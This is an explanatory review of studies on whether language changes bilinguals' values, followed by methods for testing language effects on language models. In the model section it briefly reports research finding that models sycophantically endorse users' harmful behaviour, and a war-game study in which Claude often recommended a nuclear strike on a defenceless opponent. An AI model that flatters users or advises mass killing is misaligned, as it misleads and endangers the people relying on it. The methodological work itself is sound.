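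The contrast between achievement in English and relationships in Spanish is weaker than it looks from the theme names, because the themes overlapped. The college experience theme included "mother" and "father" as well as "university" and "degree", and the relationships theme included "university", "school" and "career" as well as "father" and "siblings". When the researchers translated the word lists, people who used more words from one theme also tended to use more from the other, with correlations of 0.42 in the English essays and 0.39 in the Spanish ones. The word "family" appeared in 40% of the English essays and 47% of the Spanish ones.

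The values theme had the same name in both languages, but its English and Spanish word lists barely correlated (0.15 in the English essays and 0.08 in the Spanish), so the two versions may not measure the same thing. Together, the themes accounted for only about 14% of the variation in word use in each language. The study gives reasonable evidence that bilinguals bring up different topics in different languages, but someone who writes more about hobbies in Spanish does not necessarily care more about them.

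### Who switches, and by how much?

*One Individual, Two Identities* (Luna, Ringberg and Peracchio, 2008) reports that language caused frame switching only in bilinguals who were also bicultural. The paper's third study divided 93 bilingual Hispanic women into three groups by whether they leaned towards Anglo culture, Hispanic culture or neither. The women rated how well various self-sufficient and other-dependent characteristics described them, and how assertive they were.

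The figures below come from Language Log's *Language and personality*, a detailed critique of the work. The self-sufficiency score is the rating for self-sufficient characteristics minus the rating for other-dependent ones.

| Group | Self-sufficiency in Spanish | Self-sufficiency in English | Assertiveness in Spanish | Assertiveness in English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicultural | 0.16 | −0.48 | 5.55 | 4.91 |
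| Mainly Anglo | −0.40 | −0.70 | 4.92 | 4.94 |
| Mainly Hispanic | −0.80 | −0.35 | 4.61 | 4.84 |

Only the bicultural group showed a statistically significant change. But the mainly Hispanic group's self-sufficiency scores also differed by 0.45, in the opposite direction. In Luna and colleagues' first study, which tested 14 women six months apart, a smaller difference of 0.35 was statistically significant. Significance depends partly on sample size, and Language Log notes that the paper does not give the size of each group. The assertiveness scores are better evidence that biculturalism matters, because the other two groups' scores hardly changed.

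Language Log's main objection is that the changes were small, at about 4 to 12% of the quantity measured, but that percentage depends heavily on the choice of comparison. In the second study, 28 women sorted words while a computer timed them. They were slower when "feminine" shared a key with "self-sufficient" than when the pairing followed the traditional stereotype, by 167 milliseconds in English and 127 in Spanish. The 40-millisecond difference between the languages is about 4% of the average response time but 24% of the delay in English, which seems the more relevant comparison. This result is also harder to attribute to modesty, since the women were not rating themselves.

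The setting may also have affected the results. In the first study, three young men interviewed the women at a university in the American Midwest, and a Language Log writer asks whether the same women would have answered similarly in Mexico City. Speaking Spanish to a male interviewer in Milwaukee might bring out a sense of independence that has little to do with Hispanic culture in general. Luna and colleagues also combined women from Mexican, Puerto Rican and other backgrounds. If those backgrounds were unevenly spread across the three study groups, the apparent effect of biculturalism could partly reflect differences in origin.

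Some personality differences that seem cultural may partly reflect fluency. In *Language Dominance and Cultural Identity Predict Variation in Self-Reported Personality* (2025), 133 Hispanic bilinguals completed the Big Five Inventory in both languages. They rated themselves as more extraverted in their dominant language, whichever it was, possibly because people find it easier to be talkative in the language they speak best. If so, a person who reports being quieter in Spanish may be describing herself accurately without having adopted a different culture's outlook.

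Agreeableness and conscientiousness were higher in English, as in 2006. Neuroticism was also higher in English, although the 2006 study had found it slightly lower. Dominance may not fully explain the 2006 extraversion result, because Ramírez-Esparza and colleagues found it in both Mexico and the United States.

Using a weaker language can also change people's judgments without bringing any particular culture to mind. Zhang (2018), in *Political Implications of Bilingual Cognition*, reviews experiments in which people using a second language reacted less strongly to negative and taboo words and made different moral judgments. A comparison of English and Spanish therefore needs to include some people who are stronger in English and some who are stronger in Spanish. If all the participants speak English better than Spanish, the researcher can't separate the effect of English from the effect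 of fluency.

### Accommodation and ethnic affirmation

In most of these studies, psychologists expected bilinguals to shift towards the culture of the language they were using, which is called accommodation. Mixing Memory quotes an example from Ralston and colleagues (1995), who gave Chinese managers in Hong Kong a questionnaire about values. Those who answered in English scored closer to the American managers' average than those who answered in Chinese.

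Bilinguals can also shift the other way, answering more like their own group when they use the foreign language. This is called ethnic affirmation. Suppose a Hong Kong student reads a question in English about whether adults should obey their parents. The English might remind her of Western ideas of independence, so that she agrees less than she would in Chinese. Or she might assume that an outsider is asking, so that she stresses her Chinese identity and agrees more. Yang and Bond studied this kind of response in Hong Kong around 1980, and Zhang cites their work as early evidence that bilinguals can approve of different cultural values in different languages.

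If both responses occur, they can cancel out in an average. Suppose half of a group agrees 6 points more in English and the other half 6 points less. The average change is zero even though everyone's answer changed. A study like Ross and colleagues', which tested different people in each language, would find no difference between the group averages. Testing everyone in both languages can reveal the individual changes, if the researcher also knows how much people's answers vary when they repeat the questionnaire in one language.

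Ethnic affirmation also makes the theory harder to prove wrong, because a researcher can call a shift in one direction accommodation and a shift in the other affirmation. The bicultural women in Luna and colleagues' study were more self-sufficient in Spanish, contrary to the traditional stereotype. Luna and colleagues explained this by citing research that found Hispanic women had become more independent and Anglo women more traditional. Giving the same questions to monolingual samples, as the 2006 study did, would have shown whether that was true of the relevant groups.

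A stronger test would predict who will move in which direction. Wang and colleagues mention a possible basis for such a prediction. Mok (2022) found that people who feel a conflict between their two cultural identities sometimes respond against a culture's norms. Researchers could measure that conflict before the experiment and predict accommodation in people who feel little of it and affirmation in people who feel a lot. The prediction would fail if both groups moved in the same direction.

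## What did bilinguals' behaviour show that their self-reports did not?

Bilinguals who rate themselves as less agreeable in Spanish may really be less agreeable in Spanish, or they may be too modest to claim the trait. In *Paradox lost*, Ramírez-Esparza, Gosling and Pennebaker (2008) tried to separate these explanations by observing how Mexican-American bilinguals behaved. The participants rated their own *simpatía*, the Mexican ideal of warmth and courtesy, in English and in Spanish. The researchers then looked for simpatía in the participants' behaviour during a social interaction task in each language.

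As predicted, the participants rated themselves lower in Spanish. According to a summary of the result in a student presentation (Ray, 2021), the bilinguals showed simpatía in their behaviour even though they scored low on questionnaires that measure similar traits. This shows that low self-ratings can accompany warm behaviour. It does not show that the participants were warmer in Spanish than in English, because Ray gives no figures and does not compare the two languages.

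Simpatía includes modesty as well as kindness, so a bilingual woman who follows the ideal could treat a stranger more warmly in Spanish but rate her own warmth lower. Suppose her behaviour deserves 6 out of 10 for warmth in English and 7 in Spanish, but speaking Spanish makes her rate herself 2 points lower than she deserves. She will give herself 6 in English and 5 in Spanish. A researcher who had only the questionnaire would conclude that she is colder in Spanish, although she is actually warmer.

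But modesty is also a value. In Rodríguez-Arauz and colleagues' explanation of the theory, a question in Spanish activates the value of modesty, and the need to sound modest then lowers people's self-ratings on agreeableness and other traits. The lower score would be an expressive shift for agreeableness, but it might still come from a real change in how much modesty matters to the person. A researcher could test this by checking whether bilinguals give up more for modesty in Spanish, for example by declining credit for work that would have earned them a reward.

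Other response habits affect the Spanish answers too. Cortès (2021), in *Cultural Frame Switching of Response Styles as a Function of Language*, gave 87 Mexican-American students the same questionnaires in both languages, about a week apart and in random order. In Spanish, the students agreed more with statements overall, which would tend to raise their ratings on favourable traits. They also endorsed simpatía more strongly as a value in Spanish, which would fit the modesty theory, since people could approve of an ideal more while claiming less of it for themselves. But Cortès measured simpatía with only three statements, one of which was about whether it is better to be overdressed than underdressed. Their internal consistency was 0.35 in Spanish and 0.32 in English, below the minimum of 0.7 that researchers usually want.

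A mother playing with her toddler has less reason to worry about how she presents herself than someone filling out a self-report. Latin Times reports on a study that recorded bilingual immigrant mothers with their two-and-a-half-year-olds, first in English and then in Spanish. The researchers compared them with immigrant mothers who spoke only Spanish and European American mothers who spoke only English. According to Florida Atlantic University's *Immigrant Bilingual Latina Mothers Have Dual-language Personalities*, the bilingual mothers switched cultural practices when they switched languages. However, the toddlers may have spoken one language better than the other, which could explain some of the switch, because mothers talk differently to children who can answer them.

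### Separating the language from the listener

A change of language often comes with a change of listener. A student in Hong Kong might speak English mainly to foreigners and Cantonese mainly to other Chinese people, so a difference in her behaviour could come from the language or the listener. Researchers can separate the two by having people speak each language to each kind of listener. Pierson and Bond (1982), in *How Do Chinese Bilinguals Respond To Variations of Interviewer Language and Ethnicity?*, used this approach to study non-verbal behaviour, videotaping 64 women who were studying English in Hong Kong.

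In the first study of Chen and Bond's *Two languages, two personalities?* (2010), Hong Kong bilinguals answered personality questionnaires in Chinese or English about themselves, a typical native speaker of Chinese and a typical native speaker of English. Their answers told the researchers what they believed about each group. In the second study, the researchers collected questionnaires and observed real conversations on three occasions, varying the language and the interviewer's ethnicity.

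Students seemed more assertive, extraverted and open to new experiences when speaking English than when speaking Cantonese, according to Scientific American's *Polyglots Might Have Multiple Personalities*. In either language, observers also rated the students as more extraverted, assertive, helpful and open with a Caucasian interviewer than with a Chinese one.

Some invented scores for extraversion show why the crossing is useful.

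| Interviewer | Cantonese | English |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 5.0 | 5.5 |
| Caucasian | 5.7 | 6.2 |

Language accounts for 0.5 points of the difference and the interviewer for 0.7. A researcher who compared only Cantonese with a Chinese interviewer and English with a Caucasian one would find the combined difference of 1.2 points and might attribute it all to language. The real experiment shows that a listener can change how someone behaves even when the language stays the same. It can't show that ethnicity alone was responsible, because interviewers also differ in friendliness and in how they ask questions.

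A student's modesty can directly lower her self-ratings, but not observers' ratings of her. But observers can hear which language she is speaking, and may expect English speakers to be outgoing. Even with the same interviewer, English may make a student think of how English speakers behave. This is close to Chen and Bond's explanation that a second language brings to mind the norms and typical traits people associate with its speakers. A student who acts more assertively because it seems appropriate in English may still care about the same things as before.

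One conversation in each language may also be too few. In *Does language affect personality perception?*, Chen, Benet-Martínez and Ng (2013) found across four studies that bilinguals' personality ratings varied more in Chinese than in English, whether the bilinguals or observers did the rating. If a bilingual is talkative with friends and quiet with teachers in Chinese, but moderately talkative with both in English, a researcher who records her only with a teacher will conclude that she is generally quieter in Chinese.

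### A public goods game in Uganda

People usually give up little by being warm or assertive in conversation. Clist and Verschoor (2017), in *Multilingualism and Public Goods Provision*, gave people in eastern Uganda a decision with money at stake. They chose Nakaloke, a rural area where about 90% of residents understand both Luganda, a national language, and Lugisu, the language of the local Gisu people. The researchers interviewed potential participants beforehand and kept only those who spoke both fluently. They randomly assigned 218 people to make the decision in Luganda or Lugisu, and used only that language throughout the session, even for the traditional welcome.

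Each player received 20 tokens, together worth a little over two days' wages for a farm worker, and an anonymous partner from the same session. Both players decided how many tokens to put into a shared fund. The researchers increased the fund by half and divided it equally, so each player's payoff was

20 − own contribution + 0.75 × (own contribution + partner's contribution)

If both players contribute everything, each ends up with 0.75 × 40 = 30 tokens. If neither contributes, each keeps 20. If only one contributes everything, that player ends up with 15 and the other with 35. Each token contributed costs the player a quarter of a token and gives the partner three-quarters, whatever the partner does. A player who cares only about money should therefore contribute nothing, although the pair earns the most when both contribute everything.

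Players contributed about 30% more in Luganda than in Lugisu, with averages of 13.33 and 10.35 tokens. Just over 40% of players contributed all their tokens in Luganda, compared with about 20% in Lugisu. Two partners would earn 26.7 tokens each if both contributed the Luganda average, and 25.2 each if both contributed the Lugisu average.

Clist and Verschoor had predicted this direction from the history of the Gisu, who place a high value on self-reliance. Relatives compete for scarce land, and conflict often arises when fathers divide it among their sons. The Gisu also show unusual goodwill towards outsiders, which the researchers trace partly to the colonial period. The British ruled the Gisu through agents from the Ganda, whose language is Luganda, and punished disobedience collectively. The researchers therefore expected Lugisu to remind the Gisu of self-reliance and Luganda to remind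 them to cooperate with outsiders.

The effect was concentrated among people with ties to Gisu culture.

| Participants | Mean contribution in Luganda | Mean contribution in Lugisu | Increase in Luganda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gisu father | 15.35 | 10.04 | 53% |
| Father not Gisu | 11.56 | 10.63 | 9% |
| Gisu mother | 14.34 | 10.00 | 43% |
| Mother not Gisu | 12.31 | 10.76 | 14% |
| Lugisu is main language at home | 15.94 | 9.14 | 74% |
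| Another main language at home | 12.33 | 10.99 | 12% |

The increase was statistically significant in each group with Gisu ties and in none of the others. The smaller increases could also be real, so this alone doesn't prove that the groups responded differently. Based on a rough calculation from the published averages and test statistics, the groups' responses differ by about 2.5 standard errors when players are divided by father's ethnicity, 2.9 by home language and 1.6 by mother's ethnicity. The first two differences are unlikely to be due to chance. However, the calculation treats every player as independent, and people in the same session shared a room and may have influenced one another.

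Before contributing in the game, one player in each pair sent their partner one of two fixed messages, either proposing that both contribute everything or announcing that the sender would contribute nothing. The share who sent the cooperative message was almost identical in the two languages, at 72.4% in Luganda and 72.5% in Lugisu. But the people who sent it contributed more in Luganda, an effect of language that the messages alone would not have shown.

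### Why a changed choice may not mean a changed value

A player might contribute more in Luganda because she cares more about her partner, or because she expects her partner to contribute more and wants to reciprocate. Clist and Verschoor used the messages to distinguish between these explanations. People without Gisu ties contributed 42 to 46% more after receiving the cooperative message than after the other one, while people with Gisu ties contributed only 4 to 19% more. If the contributions of people with Gisu ties hardly depended on what their partners announced, different expectations probably don't explain why they contributed more in Luganda.

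The researchers conclude that language changed what these players thought they themselves should do. They call the evidence suggestive, which seems right, since only 30 people received the uncooperative message and dividing them by language and Gisu ties leaves very small groups. Players may also have ignored the message because they didn't believe it, and still expected partners to behave differently in the two languages.

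Even if the researchers are right, the players' underlying preferences may not have changed. Clist and Verschoor use a model in which people compromise between what they would like to do and the norms of whichever group is on their minds. Suppose a woman would like to contribute 12 tokens. In Lugisu, she thinks of a norm of contributing 4, and in Luganda, a norm of 20. If she gives her own wishes and the norm equal weight, she will contribute 8 tokens in Lugisu and 16 in Luganda, even though she would like to contribute 12 in both. The researchers note that, in this model, someone who has made self-reliance a personal ideal would contribute nothing in either language.

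If language reliably changed how she weighed her own money against other people's across many kinds of decisions, that would still be a value shift, whatever norms caused it. But a game that each person plays only once can't show such a pattern.

*How does language affect decision-making in social interactions and decision biases?* (Li, 2017) tested the role of expectations by having Chinese-English bilinguals play several games for money. In a trust game, one player decides how much money to send to another. The experimenter multiplies that amount, usually by three, and the second player decides how much to return. In a dictator game, one player divides money with someone who has no say. Researchers have also given games like these to language models.

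Li's participants were more prosocial in Chinese in the trust games, but language made no detectable difference in the individual choice games. Li therefore favours the explanation that language changes what people expect from others. Suppose a player has $10 and sends it all, so that her partner receives $30. If she expects to get $15 back in Chinese but only $5 in English, she has a selfish reason to send the money in Chinese and keep it in English. In a dictator game, the recipient can't send anything back, so she has no such reason in either language.

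The dictator games showed no effect of language, but a small experiment can easily miss a real difference. Clist and Verschoor point out that a 2010 version of Li's research had only 63 participants, who made at least 31 decisions in about 50 minutes. Language had a significant effect only in the seventh, eighth and ninth of ten games, so the order of the games may have mattered. Clist and Verschoor also suggest that students in Hong Kong may have only one cultural identity, so changing the language would not switch them to another. That is hard to reconcile with the picture experiments, in which such students did switch.

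The second player in a trust game knows how much the first player sent before she decides how much to return. If she returns more in Chinese after receiving the same amount, it can't be because she expects the first player to send more.

### The foreign-language effect

Some changes have less to do with a language's culture than with when and how a person learned the language. Psychologists call these changes the foreign-language effect and often study them with sacrificial dilemmas, in which one person must die to save several others. In the switch version, a bystander can divert a runaway trolley onto a track where it will kill one person instead of five. In the footbridge version, the only way to stop the trolley is to push someone into its path. People using a foreign language tend to be more willing to sacrifice one person to save five.

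*Foreign-language effects in cross-cultural behavioral research* (Stibbard-Hawkes, Abarbanell and colleagues, 2024) describes three proposed explanations. A foreign language may provoke weaker emotions, so the thought of killing someone is less upsetting. It may make it harder to recall moral rules learned in one's native language, such as a rule against killing. Or it may take more effort to understand, which encourages people to deliberate instead of following their first reaction.

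Research on other kinds of decision also suggests that language can change how people process a question. *The Foreign Language Effect and Disembodied Cognition* describes a well-known problem about responses to a disease, in which people tend to avoid a gamble when the options describe lives saved but prefer one when equivalent options describe lives lost. Clist and Verschoor cite studies in which bilinguals were less prone to such biases in their weaker language. A person whose answers depend less on wording may be applying the same priorities more consistently.

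Weaker emotion doesn't always change what people are willing to do. In *The foreign language effect in bilingualism* (2021), bilinguals reacted less emotionally and took less offence in their second language, but as a group they were no less willing to act prosocially. The study measured willingness, so it doesn't show whether their behaviour would also have stayed the same.

Most research on the effect comes from rich, industrialised countries. Stibbard-Hawkes and colleagues describe the earlier findings as typically robust, but tested whether they held among the Hadza, a Tanzanian people who have traditionally lived by hunting and gathering. The researchers flipped a coin to decide whether each of 129 participants would do every task in Hadzane, their own language, or in Kiswahili, which almost all Hadza also speak.

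In Kiswahili, participants were 6.2 percentage points more likely to choose to sacrifice one person to save five, with a 90% interval from slightly below zero to almost 13 points. The effect was similar in both dilemmas. Most people chose the sacrifice in either language, and about 86% did so across both dilemmas.

Language changed people's answers to a hypothetical dilemma but had little effect on how much food they gave away. In a dictator game, each participant had ten cups of maize and could give some to another Hadza camp. They gave an average of 3.2 cups, with an estimated 0.2 more in Hadzane than in Kiswahili. Once the researchers accounted for gender and camp, the difference fell to 0.08 cups, which is indistinguishable from zero.

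Language also affected participants' ratings of risk more than their bets. They could bet up to three cups of maize on a coin flip that would triple their stake or lose it. They bet an estimated 0.13 more cups in Hadzane, but a model that ignored language predicted the bets about equally well. They also rated how dangerous activities such as climbing trees and smoking would be for a friend, on a three-point scale. These ratings depended much more on language, and participants judged the risks to be greater in Kiswahili, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. Because the two tasks concern different risks, this contrast doesn't prove that the ratings were misleading. But a translated word for "dangerous" can differ slightly in meaning, which isn't a problem when bets are measured in cups of maize.

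The foreign-language effect does not easily explain the result in Uganda. Earlier research had found that people contribute less to public goods in a foreign language, but people who spoke mainly Lugisu at home contributed more in Luganda. Clist and Verschoor also found higher contributions in Luganda among people with Gisu ties who named Luganda as their main language overall, although these groups contained only 19 to 40 people.

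### Choosing measures that can disagree

To test for a value shift, a researcher should compare several kinds of measure and include at least one task in which beliefs about what others will do cannot matter. A dictator game is such a task, but other beliefs can still affect the player's choice. A player may picture a struggling neighbour in one language and a wealthy stranger in the other. The instructions should therefore describe the same recipient in both languages, and either the same experimenter should be present both times or nobody should see the decision.

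The measures should also involve the same trade-off as far as possible. For example, a researcher studying generosity could ask bilinguals how generous they are, observe whether they help someone, and have them play both a trust game and a dictator game. If they rate themselves as less generous in Spanish but give away just as much, modesty is a likely explanation. If they send more in the trust game in Spanish but give no more in the dictator game, they may simply trust their partners more. The case for a value shift would be much stronger if they also gave more to the same recipient in the dictator game and made more effort to help when nobody could repay them.

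## How can a counterbalanced language test be run on a model?

An evaluator can ask a model every question in a new conversation, which removes the need to counterbalance the order of languages. Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026) did this in *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, using a 62-statement political questionnaire in English, Spanish and French. Each prompt contained one statement and no earlier questions or answers, so fatigue and consistency with earlier answers could not affect the responses.

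Some of the precautions that psychologists take with bilinguals therefore become unnecessary, while others change.

| Precaution with bilingual people | Equivalent for a model |
|---|---|
| Vary which language comes first | Unnecessary if every question starts a new conversation and no memory feature is on |
| Wait a week between sessions | Unnecessary, and it is better to run all the languages close together |
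| Assign people to languages at random | Unnecessary, because the same model can answer in every language |
| Allow for mood, fatigue and dropouts | Count refusals and unusable replies in each language |
| Check fluency in both languages | Still necessary |
| Keep the interviewer and setting the same | Keep the instructions, sampling settings and model version the same |

The model version matters because a company can change a model without changing its name. If an evaluator asks all the English questions in March and all the Hindi ones in April, an update could look like an effect of language. Levy Yeyati and colleagues recorded the exact version that produced each reply.

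A model also lacks the life history that helps psychologists predict who will switch, such as the Gisu family ties that mattered in the Ugandan public goods game. Its closest equivalents are its training text and its developer's country. In *GYROval*, the developer's country didn't predict how much a model's answers changed between English and Russian. The four largest shifts came from two Chinese models and two Russian ones, while two models from the Russian company Yandex shifted by at most 2 percentage points.

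Telling a model to act as a bilingual is closer to role-play than to bilingualism. In *From Monolingual to Bilingual*, Yuan, Qu and colleagues (2025) told two models either that they spoke only one language or that they were bilingual in English and that language. The models then judged whether words were positive or negative. Qwen2.5-72B matched English speakers' ratings on 21% of Dutch words when told it was monolingual and 67.5% when told it was bilingual. For Chinese words, the match rate fell from 35.5% to 25.8%.

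These differences are hard to interpret because the model's stated identity and the language of its instructions changed together. The monolingual instructions were in Dutch or Chinese, and the bilingual ones were in English. Guessing between two options would score about 50%, so the lowest scores also suggest a problem with the marking, which counted "joyful" as wrong when the expected answer was "positive".

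A hundred people who answer once each can represent a population, but a hundred samples from one model are more like one person answering a hundred times. Huang, Lu and Cai (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Yes*, offer some support for treating a model as a single subject across languages. They gave eight models up to 105 moral stories in six languages and compared each model's pattern of judgments in each language with all the other patterns. After they removed what the models had in common in each language, the closest match was the same model in another language in 39 of 48 cases, compared with about 5 expected by chance. The figure fell to 15, though, when the models answered in free sentences instead of choosing between stated options.

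Two models with different names may not be separate test subjects. In *GYROval*, Alice AI LLM and YandexGPT made identical choices on all 214 scenarios for which both gave usable answers.

### Separating question language from reply language

Models usually reply in the language of the question, so changing the question language in an ordinary test usually changes the reply language too. *Do LLMs Speak the User's Language?* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that two models' reply language depended mainly on the dominant language of the latest message, even when earlier messages suggested that the user would prefer another. To separate the effects of question language and reply language, an evaluator needs a factorial design, which tests every combination of the two.

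Suppose a model advises users on 100 dilemmas that set family duty against independence. The invented scores below show the percentage of dilemmas in which its advice puts family duty first.

| | English reply | Hindi reply |
|---|---|---|
| English question | 40 | 52 |
| Hindi question | 44 | 60 |

The main effect of question language is the average change when only the question switches to Hindi. The main effect of reply language is the average change when only the reply switches. The interaction is how much the effect of question language changes with the reply language.

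Question effect = [(44 − 40) + (60 − 52)] / 2 = 6

Reply effect = [(52 − 40) + (60 − 44)] / 2 = 14

Interaction = (60 − 52) − (44 − 40) = 4

An ordinary test would compare only the 40 with the 60. The difference between those two scores is always the sum of the two main effects, here 6 + 14 = 20, but an ordinary test can't show how much each effect contributes. Other sets of scores would indicate different causes.

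| Invented pattern | English question, English reply | English question, Hindi reply | Hindi question, English reply | Hindi question, Hindi reply | Question effect | Reply effect | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the question matters | 40 | 40 | 60 | 60 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Only the reply matters | 40 | 60 | 40 | 60 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Both must be Hindi | 40 | 40 | 40 | 60 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
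| Mixing languages matters | 40 | 60 | 60 | 40 | 0 | 0 | −40 |

If only the question's language matters, the translation may have changed the question's meaning, or the model may have inferred something about the user. If only the reply's language matters, a bad translation of the dilemmas and the user's own language are both unlikely causes. The model may be following Hindi conventions of politeness, or it may weigh family duty differently when it writes in Hindi. If the advice changes only when both question and reply are in Hindi, any English in the exchange may be enough to bring back the English advice. In the last pattern, the unusual request for a reply in another language changes the advice, and an ordinary test would find nothing.

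So a reply effect narrows down the explanations, but doesn't by itself show a value shift.

The instruction about the reply language should appear in all four conditions, including those where the model would have used that language anyway. Otherwise the instruction itself could cause a difference between conditions. The evaluator also has to check that the model obeyed. In *When Language Shapes Thought* (2025), which tested factual knowledge, Llama 3 models replied mostly in English to Chinese and Korean questions until the prompt specified otherwise. Software can do much of this checking. In a sample of 100 replies, Jang and colleagues' detector could not classify 20, many of which mixed two languages. On the replies it did classify, it agreed with each of two language experts about 94% of the time.

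With n languages there are n² combinations, or 256 for 16 languages. An evaluator can reduce this to 3n − 2, or 46, by testing each language with itself and pairing English with every other language in both directions.

A single prompt can also mix languages. Asseri and Asseri (2026), in *Calibrated to Whom?*, tested JEV, a model that returns probabilities for fixed options instead of writing a reply. They changed the described respondent from American to Saudi and compared the change in JEV's answers with a published difference between the two countries. In English, the answers reproduced 87% of that difference, and in Arabic 62%. By putting the description in one language and the survey question in the other, they found that the smaller Arabic difference came mainly from the survey questions being in Arabic.

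### Changing the language of the reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they reply. If an evaluator can see that reasoning and set its language, the reasoning language becomes a third factor, giving eight combinations for two languages. *MET* (2026) keeps the question and reply in the same language and changes only the language of the reasoning. It also reports how much of the reasoning was in the intended language.

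*Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (Li, Kang and De Bie, 2026) varied the language of moral dilemmas and the language of reasoning independently. The study used 847 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and 1,048 from a Chinese collection. Nine models judged each dilemma in all four combinations of English and Chinese. On the Reddit dilemmas, changing the reasoning language moved the share of "acted wrongly" verdicts by an average of 7.2 percentage points, and changing the dilemma's language moved it by 3.5. For dilemmas from the Chinese collection, the averages were 6.9 and 3.3.

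Reasoning language looks twice as important as the dilemma's language on this measure, but the dilemma's language changed at least as many individual verdicts. By our average of Li and colleagues' figures for the nine models, the reasoning language reversed 17.8% of Reddit verdicts and the dilemma's language reversed 18.3%. For the Chinese dilemmas, the averages are 13.1% and 16.1%. Reasoning in Chinese tended to make verdicts more lenient, while changes caused by the dilemma's language went both ways and largely cancelled out.

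The instructions also changed more than the reasoning language. They began "You are a native Chinese speaker who thinks exclusively in Chinese" and required the final output in Chinese too, so the effect could come from the stated identity or the reply language. Li and colleagues told three models to answer in Chinese but keep the moral standards they would use in English. This reduced the number of changed verdicts by 12 to 33%, but the test had only 30 dilemmas. Claude's rate of changed verdicts fell from 11.5% to 7.7%, a difference of about one verdict.

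Gemini-2.5-Flash and o4-mini did not reason in Chinese when instructed to, so Li and colleagues left them out of this comparison. Six of the nine remaining models reasoned in English about Chinese dilemmas at least 94% of the time, but Ernie did so for only 37% of the translated Reddit dilemmas and none of those originally written in Chinese. Among these six models, reasoning language had an effect of 5.2 points and the dilemma's language 3.5, so the gap between the two effects was smaller.

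Li and colleagues also estimated how much considerations such as harm, equality and loyalty influenced each model's verdicts. The ranking of these considerations stayed similar across the language conditions, with an average rank correlation of 0.88, while overall harshness changed. They conclude that the models kept their priorities and applied them more leniently in Chinese. Verdicts of right or wrong don't show why a model is more lenient. It may be reluctant to criticise the user, which would be an expressive shift if its advice stayed the same, or it may give less weight to the people the user has wronged, which would be a value shift.

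In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) found a much larger effect in a fictional strategy game. Claude Sonnet 4.6 advised a country that was already winning and could destroy its defenceless opponent with nuclear weapons. The table shows how often the model recommended a launch in 30 runs of each combination.

| | Told to reason in English | Told to reason in Japanese |
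|---|---|---|
| English prompt | 93% | 37% |
| Japanese prompt | 80% | 7% |

The reasoning instruction has a main effect of −64.5 points, the prompt language has a main effect of −21.5, and their interaction is −17. A bad translation of the game can't explain the fall from 93% to 37%, because the game was in English in both conditions.

However, an English prompt with no instruction about reasoning produced a launch rate of only 40%. Telling the model to reason in English, which it would probably have done anyway, more than doubled that rate. The required reply format also put the chosen action before the written explanation, so Touchent could read only reasoning that came after the choice. The instruction may have affected hidden reasoning before the choice, but Touchent could not check what language that reasoning was in. The 120 runs are good evidence about the one scenario they all used,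 but weak evidence about how the model treats human life in general.

### Changing language during a conversation

New conversations remove the effects of order, but sometimes the evaluator wants to study those effects. In *Beyond Bilingual* (2026), multilingual users switched languages between messages to a chatbot, but mixed languages in only 1.6 to 3.2% of their messages. A test that changes language from one message to the next is therefore fairly realistic.

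In the simplest version, the evaluator asks one question in English and the next in Arabic, then reverses the order in other conversations. The two questions should be closely matched but not identical, because the model can copy its earlier answer to a repeated question. Each question should appear equally often in each position. The carry-over from English is the score for an Arabic question that follows an English one, minus the score for the same Arabic question in a new conversation. The carry-over from Arabic may differ, so the evaluator can measure it in the same way.

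A longer version switches back to the first language. Suppose the average score in new conversations is 60 in English and 45 in Arabic, and the first English answer in each conversation scores 60.

| Second answer, in Arabic | Third answer, in English | What the invented scores suggest |
|---|---|---|
| 45 | 60 | The current language determines the answer |
| 58 | 60 | The model stays close to its first answer |
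| 45 | 47 | The Arabic exchange has a lasting effect |

The last pattern could also come from the length of the conversation. In *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026), neutral clarifications reduced the average accuracy of eight models by 4.4 percentage points, although they changed neither the task nor the correct answer. Judgments may drift as well. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) cites evidence that persuasion over several messages can change a model's stance. The evaluator should therefore run some conversations entirely in English. If the third answers in those conversations also score 47, Arabic did not cause the pattern.

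An evaluator can also write the earlier part of the conversation, which a psychologist can't do with a person's memories. Touchent supplied the first nine rounds of the game, so the model couldn't influence them. In a language test, the evaluator could give the model the same earlier answer in English in some conversations and Arabic in others. Any difference in the next answer would then come from the earlier answer's language or how it was translated.

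### Would the model stand by its other answer?

Another test is whether a model will endorse the advice it gave in another language. The evaluator collects an Arabic answer in a new conversation and has someone translate it into English. The evaluator then shows the model the translation in a separate English conversation, says it is the model's own earlier answer, and asks whether the model stands by it.

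Models tend to agree with users, which researchers call sycophancy, and this could bias the test. Li and colleagues cite research in which models endorsed users' behaviour even when it was harmful. A model might therefore accept the Arabic answer because the user seems to expect it to. It might also reject the answer because it takes the question as a hint that something is wrong.

To measure this, the evaluator can also show the model an answer it never gave that recommends the opposite of its own. Suppose the model accepts its own answer 80% of the time and the opposite answer 75% of the time. Only the 5-point difference, not the 80% acceptance rate, is evidence that the model favours its own advice.

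In a better test, the evaluator shows the model the English and Arabic answers side by side, without saying where they came from, and asks which gives better advice. The evaluator should vary which answer comes first, and translate the English answer into Arabic and back so that rough wording from translation doesn't reveal which answer was originally Arabic. The evaluator should then repeat the comparison in Arabic. If the model picks the English answer in both languages, the original Arabic answer was probably a mistake or the result of weak Arabic. If it picks the English answer in English and the Arabic answer in Arabic, its judgment probably depends on the language, and the evaluator has a better reason to look for a value shift.

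### Why more samples are a poor substitute for more questions

An evaluator who asks one question 200 times in each language can estimate the difference for that question very precisely. But a claim about values covers questions that the evaluator didn't ask. For such a claim, the main unit of replication is the question, and the uncertainty in the average difference is

standard error = √[(τ² + 2s²/K) / Q]

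Q is the number of questions, K is the number of samples per question in each language, s is the typical variation between samples, and τ is how much the true effect of language varies from question to question. Suppose s is 6 points, τ is 10 points, and the evaluator can collect 200 replies in each language. The standard error is 10.0 points with one question sampled 200 times, 3.2 with 10 questions sampled 20 times each, and 1.2 with 100 questions sampled twice each.

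*GYROval* shows how much the choice between counting responses and counting questions can matter. Each of its 11 models repeatedly answered about 112 questions on each of two value scales, in English and Russian. After correction for multiple tests, 11 of the 22 differences between languages were statistically significant when the researchers treated every response as independent, but none were when they treated each question as one observation.

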